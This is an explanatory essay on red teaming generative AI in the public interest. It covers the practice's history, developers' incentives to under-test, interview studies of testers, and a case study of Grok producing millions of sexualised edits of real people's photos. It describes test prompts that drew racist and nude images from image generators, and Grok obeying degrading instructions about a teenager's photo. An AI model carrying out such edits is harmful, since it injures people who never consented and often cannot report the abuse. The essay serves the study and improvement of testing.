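# Red teaming AI in the public interest: what it requires and why so little of it is done

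## What red teaming is, and what it would mean for it to serve the public

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, or cause harm, in order to find its flaws. Military staffs do it to war plans, and security teams do it to computer networks. Companies that build generative AI, which produces text, images or sound from plain-language prompts, have done it to their models since about 2022. A tester may try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse to give, or type harmless-looking phrases into an image generator to see what it produces. A "flaw" here is any behaviour that causes or allows harm, whether or not a security engineer would call it a vulnerability.

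Developers (the companies or other bodies that build a model or the product around it) do most of this testing themselves or contract it out. Public-interest red teaming would be accountable to the people a system affects, not only to its developer, in the questions it asks, who does the testing and how the findings are used. Very little red teaming is like this. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), the main study of the idea, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants and on the researchers' observation of three public events. It comes from Data & Society, a New York research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that works on flaws in AI systems.

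### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams work on the security of classified computer systems. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to argue against their own side's assumptions.

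Computer security also brought in outsiders, though slowly. According to Singh and colleagues, governments and newspapers treated hackers as criminals in the 1980s. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying strangers who reported security flaws in their software. Social media companies then came to depend on users to flag harmful posts. Generative AI changed the source of the harm, because the company's own product now creates the offensive text or picture. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another, OpenAI brought in experts to probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public competition on models from eight developers.

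People disagree about whether all this should be called red teaming. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when people call tests of fairness or transparency red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security work, and recommends that AI red teams also test the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues object that red teaming, once an exercise in critical thinking about whole plans and organisations, has narrowed in AI to finding flaws in single models. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described the job as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while another participant likened it to content moderation.

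The public has a stake in this dispute because many harms involve no attacker. For example, someone can ask a medical chatbot an honest question and get dangerous advice. One practitioner disliked using the term "red teaming" for tests of harmful content because "it does cast our users as the adversary". Another said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming broadly, as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". It counted discriminatory outputs as flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition went well beyond security and did not require anyone to mount an attack. The order took a narrower view of who would do the testing. "Often" allows for exceptions, but the drafters hardly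 seem to have had in mind a journalist who tests a chatbot against the company's wishes.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare two models. A red teamer chooses each new prompt based on the previous reply and produces a collection of examples, which can't be compared across models the way scores can. Developers turn to red teaming because benchmarks work poorly for systems that accept almost any input and that people use in ways nobody planned. An industry safety practitioner told Singh and colleagues in September 2023 that red teaming fills in because "we don't have very good evaluation right now".

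In a penetration test, security specialists look for vulnerabilities in a defined target, such as a company's servers. Security red teaming also tests the company's staff and procedures. "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," said Will Pearce, a security practitioner and one of the interviewees. His job was to tell the company that it needed a risk assessment. By that standard, much of what AI companies call red teaming is closer to penetration testing, or to the routine checks that should precede any release.

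An audit ends in a judgement about whether a system meets some standard or law, and that judgement is worth little if the auditor has a stake in it. Red teams issue no such judgement, and traditionally they have never had to be disinterested. They are expected to think independently, which an employee can do, and they succeed if the client improves. Singh and colleagues note this contrast without emphasising it, but it is central to the subject. Red teaming began as a service to the organisation being tested, and it does not become public scrutiny merely because that organisation now makes something everybody uses.

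### The four usual steps

Most red teaming of generative AI follows the same sequence:

1. An organiser gathers testers, who may be employees, hired specialists, crowdworkers on piece rates or members of the public.
2. The developer gives them access, or they use what anyone can use. Access runs from a public chat window to a version of the model without its safety filters, and occasionally to the developer's internal documents and staff.
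3. The testers try to elicit bad behaviour, nearly always by writing prompts and adapting them to the replies.
4. Someone analyses the evidence, decides which results count, and uses them to fix the system or to build tests for the next one.

Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in July 2023, is an example of this sequence. The organisers invited anyone to submit prompts that looked safe but led text-to-image models to produce unsafe pictures. "People eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Prompts containing "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. An ordinary user could have typed these prompts without meaning any harm. The organisers expected people to disagree about what was unsafe, and allowed for this when they checked and analysed the data.

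That allowance is less common than it should be. One practitioner defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", but didn't specify which human. The people who write the testers' instructions and those who later sort the results have usually decided whose judgment counts.

Red teaming can prove that a system has a flaw, but not that the system is safe. James Anderson made the same point in a 1972 study of computer security, which Singh and colleagues quote. He wrote that when a team of attackers fails, the system's security can only be called "unknown", and added that he knew of no such team that had failed.

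### Three meanings of "in the public interest"

People who want red teaming to serve the public may be asking for any of three things, and arguments about it go wrong when people confuse the three.

One element of red teaming in the public interest is scrutiny by people independent of the developer. Evaluators are more independent the more they, rather than the developer, control what they test, how they test it and what they publish. An outside evaluator (a person or organisation that tests a system but isn't employed by its developer) can still have very little independence if the developer sets the scope and can veto the report.

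Red teaming that serves the public also pays attention to third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither build nor use the system, such as someone whose photograph a stranger has altered with an image generator. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. A user who gets bad answers can complain or take her money elsewhere, but the person in the photograph was never a customer.

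The remaining demand is that affected people have a say in what counts as harm. This makes little difference for some risks, such as leaks of private data, which nearly everyone agrees a model should not cause. But people disagree about what the harm is in fairness or stereotyping, and how serious it is, so whoever writes the testers' instructions settles the dispute without the wider public. A responsible-AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that having to apply the company's judgement of right and wrong to the work "erases" crowdworkers' "own values".

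A test can satisfy one of these demands and fail the other two. In 2023 Anthropic described "frontier threats" red teaming, in which it tested whether its own models could help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This work addresses third-party harm, since the victims of such an attack would have had nothing to do with the model. But it is not independent scrutiny, because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the potential victims had no say in what the testers looked for. Their lack of say probably matters little here, because people's objections to such attacks are already known. The lack of independence matters more, because outsiders have to trust the company's account of what it tried and what it left out.

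In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, put election questions to five leading language models. State and local election officials and experts rated the answers for accuracy, bias, completeness and harmfulness. The exercise was fairly independent because no developer led it, but ordinary voters had at most an indirect say in what counted as a harmful answer.

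### Protected or used

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Much of current practice suggests it is a resource. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI's effects in the world, describes public red teaming as members of the public interacting with AI systems under controlled conditions, to complement the experts and widen the range of risks tested. That is a sensible reason to invite people, but it gives them no say in what happens to their findings. A community college student who took part at DEF CON liked the event's openness but suspected that behind the friendly appearance the companies were "just harvesting data".

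Singh and colleagues instead propose something closer to an ongoing inquiry than a method. Testers would examine the model's replies, how an organisation came to build the model, and the society that receives it. The public could take part before the product was finished. At public events, people can judge only systems that already exist, which Singh and colleagues see as a sign of unequal power. They compare the prompts collected at these events to flags on social media posts, which force a complaint into a category that somebody else chose.

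They would also start from harms that people have already suffered, and ask whether the person expected to be safe and whether the public would call that expectation reasonable. Their example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after his grandmother's death and relied on Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly suggested that he could claim the bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The test has some appeal because it needs no technical knowledge, but it fits users better than third parties. Moffatt's expectation came from his choice to consult the chatbot, and someone whose face appears in a fake image made no such choice.

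The researchers openly state that they want to prevent harms such as stereotyping, toxic language and false information, and that both their organisations want governments to attend to the full range of AI harms. They name philanthropic and academic funders and no AI developers. However, the Alliance helped host the DEF CON event that the report examines. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own networks and do not claim that their sample is representative. Nearly all the interviews they quote date from the second half of 2023, when the systems at issue were mostly chatbots and image generators. The report is therefore a good guide to how people close to this work reason and disagree, but much weaker evidence of how common any practice is. Majumdar and colleagues also judge that the public-interest side of red teaming "remains underdeveloped", but they cite the same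 report for this, and two of the three belong to the Alliance.

### Which public

Affected people don't all agree, which makes it harder to give them a say. The American philosopher John Dewey, on whom Singh and colleagues build, thought there were many publics, each formed when a problem affects a group of people and they organise to express their concern. He assumed that their interests would clash, and he thought democracy should "bring these conflicts out into the open" where people could weigh the competing claims.

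Washington and Cheung (2024), in *Public Interest*, are warier, because appeals to the public interest have often served a few people. New York took part of the land for Central Park from Seneca Village, a community of free Black landowners. The state let Black men vote only if they owned property worth at least $250, and the village was home to 10 of the city's 100 eligible Black voters, so some residents lost their vote when they lost their land. In Bengaluru, the city government won praise for putting land records online in 2006. The researcher Bhuvaneswari Raman later documented how this made it easier to steal land from owners with little technical skill.

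AI developers have run into the same difficulty. Google tried to stop its Gemini model from picturing every chief executive as a white man by quietly adding terms for diversity to users' prompts. In February 2024 the model generated images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and people argued about both the historical inaccuracy and whether Google should have made the correction at all. Red teams drawn from opposite sides of that argument would have reported different flaws.

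Washington and Cheung would begin with the people whom the usual design leaves out. Their example is the curb cut, the small ramp from pavement to street. Disability advocates in Berkeley built one without a permit in the 1970s, and people with pushchairs and luggage also benefited. The early ramps, however, worked against people with impaired sight, a problem that testers who consulted only wheelchair users would have missed. Later designs added raised bumps to mark the edge of the road.

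## Why a developer's own testing falls short of what the public needs

Developers have reasons to test their own models. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales, and one that leaks a client's files can lead to a lawsuit. But a company weighs the cost of finding a flaw against what the flaw would cost the company itself, and AI systems often hurt people who never deal with the company. Economists would therefore expect the company to test less than the public would want, even if all its staff are honest and good at their jobs.

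*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this argument about AI. A court may buy software that estimates how risky it is to release an accused person before trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffers rather than the court that bought it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so widespread that it is hard to attribute them to any one company. Future generations can't penalise today's companies for harming them. The paper concludes that AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing such harms.

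### A worked example

Suppose a developer can find and fix a flaw in its image generator for $4 million. If it does nothing, the expected harm (the average across possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood) is $10 million. The developer would bear $2 million of that through lost sales and lawsuits, and people whose photographs are altered by strangers would bear the other $8 million.

| | Developer pays | Other people bear | Total |
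|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the flaw | $4 million | nothing | $4 million |
| Leave it | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |

The developer saves $2 million by leaving the flaw alone, but society as a whole loses $6 million. Even a careful manager who understood the table perfectly would choose the second row if they answered only for the company's accounts.

More generally, let C be the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, H the expected harm, and s the share of that harm the developer bears. The public gains from a fix whenever H is greater than C, but the developer gains only when s × H is greater than C. In the example, C/H is 4/10, so the developer would act only if it bore more than 40% of the harm, and it bears 20%. At that share, the expected harm must be more than five times the cost of the fix before the developer has a financial reason to act. Any $4 million fix that would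 prevent between $4 million and $20 million of harm therefore goes undone.

The 20% might break down as follows. Half of the harm comes to light, people can trace half of that to this developer, and the developer pays for four fifths of what they trace (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2). If outside testers brought all of the harm to light, the share would double to 40%, and the developer would be indifferent. Publicity can therefore make a large difference without any change in the law, though here it would also take slightly better tracing or fuller compensation to move the developer past indifference.

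Liability law influences developers through how much they must pay for harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could then regulate AI companies, since an insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But insurers have no such reason where the victim has no claim, because the developer isn't liable. Insured companies also tend to be less careful about harm to others than about harm to themselves, because an accident that hurts the company itself causes losses that no payout can make up for.

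### Reasons not to look

The example treats finding and fixing as one decision. In practice a company first decides whether to look, and several things discourage it.

A company that finds a flaw in testing and releases the product anyway has created evidence against itself, while one that never looked can say it did not know. Not testing isn't always safer, because a court can ask what a careful company would have found, and not looking is a poor excuse where the rest of the industry runs the test. The temptation to avoid testing is probably strongest for harms that nobody tests for yet. Direct evidence that companies avoid tests for this reason is scarce, since they would be unlikely to put it in writing. In *Organization Matters*, a tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid "a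 lot of potential trouble later on". The trouble may have been legal, but expensive repairs seem more likely.

Findings also benefit people who did not pay for them. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers had made on one of its early models (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and any competitor can try them on its own product. The public benefits, but whoever paid the crowdworkers gets a poor return. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three other specialists about involving the public in AI development. One interviewee suggested that publishing the methods might be a commercial risk because it could give away intellectual property.

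An outsider who could look for the flaw instead has a similar problem. Suppose that, of the $4 million in the example, finding the flaw costs $2.5 million and repairing it costs $1.5 million. The developer won't pay for both. But if an outsider found the flaw and reported it, the developer would repair it, because spending $1.5 million would avoid a $2 million loss. The public would be far better off, while the outsider would be $2.5 million poorer and have nothing to sell. Public-interest red teaming can therefore go unfunded even when it is worth much more than it costs.

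Late testing competes with the launch, although several practitioners told Singh and colleagues that red teaming works best late, when the product's purpose and setting are clear. For a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) the developer plans to publish, testing before release is also the last chance to remove a dangerous ability, because nobody can recall the copies. One industry practitioner's team limits red teaming to major releases because testing every variation would be "really expensive" and would slow down experiments. Late testing also makes any fix that requires redesigning the system more expensive, so fewer fixes look worthwhile.

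### What testers say about their work

*Organization Matters* gives the most detailed account of these pressures. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, contractors and five university researchers. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release.

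A team of contractors testing weather prediction software broke into its back end, paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and made it produce reports of invented disasters. Managers at first liked the reports as material for social media promotion, but later grew furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The weakness was in the system's design, and the defending team could not fix it. At a company with a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, early results did not meet Apple's app store requirements, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

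The red teams were usually small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Their instructions could also be narrow, and a team that worked through a keyword list thoroughly could still miss every harm that had no keyword. A specialist testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by state agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it.

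An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would not be the least compliant on safety but would "aim to be the second least". She said that being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers.

These interviews show how testing can go wrong, but not how often it does. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and their average age was 26. The keyword lists reflect Chinese rules on speech, and developers elsewhere may well behave differently. But expensive late changes and outnumbered testers don't depend on Chinese law. In one of the better examples, staff at a company building an AI for psychological therapy saw signs of distress in a test user and arranged for a human counsellor to step in.

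Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed people about public participation in general, not red teaming. They found similar problems among people who wanted to consult the public. Companies didn't reward the work, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. One interviewee recalled that after a project, the company told the team to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The researchers belong to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology companies but takes no money from them.

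Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because people with no product to launch also test narrowly. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Fifteen were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study provides little direct evidence about companies.

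Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets, often to compare their results fairly with earlier papers, and so adopted those datasets' definitions of harm along with the prompts. One participant chose mostly prompts about illegal acts as the "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. A celebrity targeted by such a story might have ranked them differently. Another participant's team, building a dataset about stigmas, asked people for examples and read research papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red teaming. One of them observed that machines can't reliably judge instructions for making poison gas, and that a professional has to do it.

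The participants had practical reasons for most of these choices. Reusing a dataset is quick, reviewers recognise it, and human judges are hard to recruit. But this means the same few lists of harms are used in project after project, and even an independent tester who borrows one will overlook much of what a company would.

### "Security theater"

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether AI red teaming was security theater, meaning precautions that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They collected public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public competition at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers.

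All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led to a decision against releasing the model. The organisers published specific examples of what they found in only half of the cases, and none published the full cost. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had worked. Testers with little time tended to repeat whatever attack was easiest, and harder problems may have gone untested.

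The researchers thought that red teaming was useful and that companies might be doing it effectively in private. But they argued that offering it as an answer to every worry a regulator might have "verges on security theater".

No exercise stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence against developers' testing than it seems. The researchers found their cases through published reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model after testing might well have published nothing. A developer can also respond properly to a serious finding by fixing the flaw and then releasing the model. The lack of information about fixes is a stronger criticism, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company repaired its model or only says it did.

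Outsiders can now read much more about company testing than they could when Feffer and colleagues began. In May 2024 the Council of the European Union adopted the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose how they test them adversarially. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists published reports describing such work on five systems, from GPT-4 to o1. Microsoft has published its internal scheme for classifying threats, along with five case studies, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). But developers still write these reports and decide how much to include beyond what the law requires.

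*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that people still disagree about what counts as red teaming and when it works. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) examines the charge that red teaming is theater and attributes the problem to how easily the practice can be adjusted. Different views of safety lead to different ideas of the threat, so when people raise a concern, a developer can nearly always point to some red teaming, whether or not it addressed that concern.

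### Whose job is it?

The professional dispute over what "red teaming" means also affects what gets tested. Security specialists usually begin with an attacker and ask what that person could make the system do. Responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as unfair treatment and offensive content, are more likely to begin with the person who receives the output. They would consider an AI hiring assistant that ranks women lower an urgent problem, but some security specialists would say it isn't a red team's problem.

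One security practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed said red teams should look for problems nobody has considered, not do routine checks. An expert on AI governance complained that developers recruit testers with no relevant training and then treat their results as valid. If a company already has people who check for bias, it makes sense to save its scarce red teamers for something else.

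An expert in auditing algorithms told Singh and colleagues the opposite. Protecting a computer network takes a hacker's mindset because the likely intruder is a hacker, but anyone can use a chatbot. She often felt that experts like her were "less representative" of the people who would use the system.

Calling the work "red teaming" matters mainly when a company funds red teaming but no separate checks for everyday harms. The name then influences which department gets the budget, whom that department hires and what counts as success. Twenty of the 22 participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues saw red teaming as a search for prompts that break the model. Researchers who see it this way commonly score their work by attack success rate, the proportion of attempts that produce a forbidden reply. That rate may leave out a biased answer to an innocent question, because the question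 was not an attack.

Evidence on actual budgets is indirect, but it supports the same conclusion. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, subject specialists had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes used versions of the model without safety filters. Crowdworkers got standard access and roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task. According to Singh and colleagues, companies rely on crowdworkers and volunteers to learn what particular social groups find harmful, partly because they are cheaper and easier to recruit than specialists. This suggests that the people best placed to recognise everyday harms tend to have less time to look for them than specialists do.

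There can be a large literature on forbidden content and still very little on how a model treats people who ask it ordinary questions. Of the 104 papers Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and only 19 with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. (Fourteen covered both and two neither.) The researchers thought contested risks were getting too much attention. But their contested category also includes bomb-making instructions and sexual images, and much of this research is about tricking a model into producing them.

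The two professions can share a team. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 that looks for security holes as well as offensive or false output. Majumdar and colleagues want closer ties between people who work on AI and those who work on cybersecurity.

### What companies can say in reply

Companies do test on a large scale, which is the obvious objection to the incentive argument. Microsoft's team has worked on more than 100 products, and OpenAI has brought in outside testers since 2022. Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied lasted six or seven months before release. In a survey they cite, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should hire external red teams before deploying powerful models.

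Developers' own testing falls short of what the public needs partly because they fear embarrassment. A responsible-AI practitioner at a technology company told Singh and colleagues that text from the company's model should be held to a higher standard than text from its users, because readers may take it as the company speaking. Customers also influence what companies test. Another practitioner joked that somebody paying a billion dollars for a medical AI would not be using it to create swear words. The buyer would worry about wrong medical advice, and the seller would have to bring in doctors to test for it.

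Insiders also have advantages that outsiders can rarely match. They can learn how colleagues trained the model and which other systems it connects to. They can test an unfinished version, report a flaw and check the fix the next day. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that testers who don't know the system this well struggle to know where to begin.

The same practitioners acknowledged that people who know a system well tend to look for the failures they already know. A university researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that internal testers who understand how a model was trained look for bugs along the same lines and become "less creative". Testers can also know a model well without knowing much about the people it affects. When the interviewers asked testers whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers. One said teenagers, and another said only the customers of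 her own shopping platform.

The companies' reply is strongest where the harm also hurts the company. If a business customer would notice the flaw, know whom to blame and cancel the contract, the developer's share of the harm may be close to 100%, and its interests then largely match the public's. This can hold even when the victims are third parties, as in Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a disaster would threaten the company's survival, and many people who work on AI safety would want to prevent it even if it posed no financial risk to the company.

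The reply is much weaker for harms that are small, scattered or hard to trace. A woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude image of her may never learn which company's model he used. A job applicant can't see that hiring software ranked her below a man with an identical application. Embarrassment can influence a company only if somebody discovers the harm, and even then its effect is uncertain. One interviewee at a large company told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines about the industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". That was one person's impression, formed before most companies sold chatbots, but it is a reason not to rely on bad press alone.

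A developer's own testing also falls short when a product should be kept off the market. An internal team can recommend a filter or a week's delay. Feffer and colleagues doubt that it would ever recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to launch. Outside testers could recommend that more easily, but they often have no power to enforce it.

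## Deciding whose harms to test for

A test for the public should start with the people who could get hurt, rather than with a likely attacker, and work back from them to the prompts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe what the tool does and where its output goes. A picture in a private chat reaches fewer people than the same picture posted as a public reply.
2. List the people affected. They include users, people whom the output depicts or describes, people about whom somebody makes a decision using the output, bystanders, and institutions such as courts and schools.
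3. For each of them, write down a harm in words that person might use. "Image abuse" is too vague to test. "A classmate makes a nude picture of me and the whole school sees it" gives the tester an input, an output and an audience.
4. Work out who would notice the harm, and whether they could report it.
5. Mark the harms that no paying customer would complain about, and set aside testing time for those first. The developer already has a commercial reason to look for the others.

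For a tool that edits photographs, the result might look like this:

| Who | What could happen | Who would notice, and could they report it? | Would a paying customer complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | An ordinary request returns an insulting or sexual version of the user's own photo | The user, straight away | Yes |
| People in the photo | A stranger undresses them or puts them in a degrading scene | They may never see it, or may have no account to report it from | No, the customer got what he asked for |
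| People decided about | A school or employer punishes someone over a faked picture | They learn of the punishment, but perhaps not which tool made the picture | No |
| Bystanders | Relatives or strangers come across the result | They can report a public post but not a private one they never see | Rarely |
| Institutions | Courts, newsrooms and police spend time on faked evidence | Their staff, usually after the damage | Only if they also buy the tool |

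Whose harms to focus on depends on the product. For software that ranks job applications, most of the testing would concern harms to applicants. A list of harms drawn up in an office will have gaps, so it helps to show it to someone from each affected group before writing any prompts.

### Grok and the people in the photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. Anyone on X can ask it something by replying to a post, and its answer is public. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed official account of how its image tools developed. In March 2025, xAI let users ask Grok's public account to create pictures, and about a month later it let them ask for edits to existing ones. A July upgrade made Grok better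 at preserving the face of the person in the original picture. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those other people had posted.

Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

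The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, put the total at about three million, including images of men and children. It classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, 101 of them probably of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, which also gave the widely quoted figure of 23,000 images of children. Because the sample had only 101 such images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

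The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and neither estimate establishes who had consented. Some of the pictures may show people who requested them, or people who don't exist. But other evidence suggests that most requests came from someone other than the person pictured. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. That figure covers questions as well as image requests. Only 6% of a separate set of 20,000 Grok images showed recognisable public figures.

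In one thread, a teenager posted a photo of herself with a harmless request to Grok. Within a few replies, other users had given Grok sexual and degrading instructions about the same photo, and Grok had carried them out. She was both a user of the tool and one of its victims, so testers can't assume that users and victims are different people.

X restricted the public account to paying subscribers on January 8, and a week later said it would stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled public conversations between February 19 and March 27 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, about 3%, a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok produced it. Only 57 of the requests were worded as if the user was the person shown.

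Comparing that 3% with the Center's 65% doesn't show how well the restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, a much narrower category, and had no comparable data from before the changes. They classed about 23% of the people targeted as private individuals, but the AI model they used to sort people by public role was right only 52% of the time.

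### What the companies had assessed

The Canadian regulator found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken privacy law, because they lacked valid consent from the people depicted and because a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies disagreed, arguing that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate and that they themselves were taking all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. The regulator replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

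Its findings on the companies' earlier risk assessments are especially useful to testers. X had assessed the privacy risks of an older image model but did not update the assessment for the new one until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the public account, which it regarded as just another way to reach existing functions. The regulator thought the public account needed its own assessment because everyone who could see the thread could see the picture.

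xAI had foreseen the harm itself. In its assessment it wrote that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. But it considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk given its safeguards, which included limits on people who had not logged in and the power to ban those who had. Such measures make sense against a few determined abusers. According to the regulator, xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might do it.

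The EU's Digital Services Act also required X to look for risks of this kind, because it obliges very large platforms to assess the dangers their services create. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has published three annual reports under the act and that none mentions Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely related to it, and that X should not have been free to leave it out.

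The European Commission began an investigation in January 2026 and had not decided the case by early December. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its own on January 12. In mid-October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to X's duties on illegal content, on which it had not yet made a finding.

### What a test would have had to cover

In a useful test before launch, the tester would have started with an ordinary clothed photo of someone else and asked for one small change after another. The tester would also have checked where the results appeared and how easily an unskilled person could repeat a prompt that worked. Testers can't recreate a million users, but they can consider what would happen if that many people did the same thing.

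They would have had to repeat the work whenever the product changed. The new button in December mattered even if the model behind it had stayed the same, because it put an editing tool beside every stranger's photograph.

X's system for reporting abusive images also needed testing. X told the Canadian regulator that by March 6 it had removed 126 abusive posts following reports from users in Canada. That count leaves out anyone who never saw the picture of herself. In an earlier audit of X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images as non-consensual nudity and X removed none within three weeks, although it quickly removed images they had reported for copyright infringement. Some victims can't report anything, such as Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed. Grok edited a picture of her corpse to put her in a bikini, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual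 image abuse to the masses*.

This kind of testing doesn't need a large laboratory. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters describe giving Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

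The rivals' refusals show that a company could build a tool that declined these requests, though the scandal may already have led the rivals to tighten their rules. xAI's own assessment is stronger evidence that it could have anticipated the abuse.

The reporters also avoided creating new victims by using their own photos. A beginner's guide from Indicator recommends using synthetic people or pictures of objects, and warns against ever making a nude of an identifiable person. The law limits tests involving images of children even when the tester means well, as the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues in an op-ed quoted in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*.

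European law now more clearly protects the person in the photograph, even if they aren't a customer. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

### A fixed list or an open search

Once testers know whom they want to protect, they can either write a fixed list of harms with prompts for each or explore freely and follow whatever looks promising.

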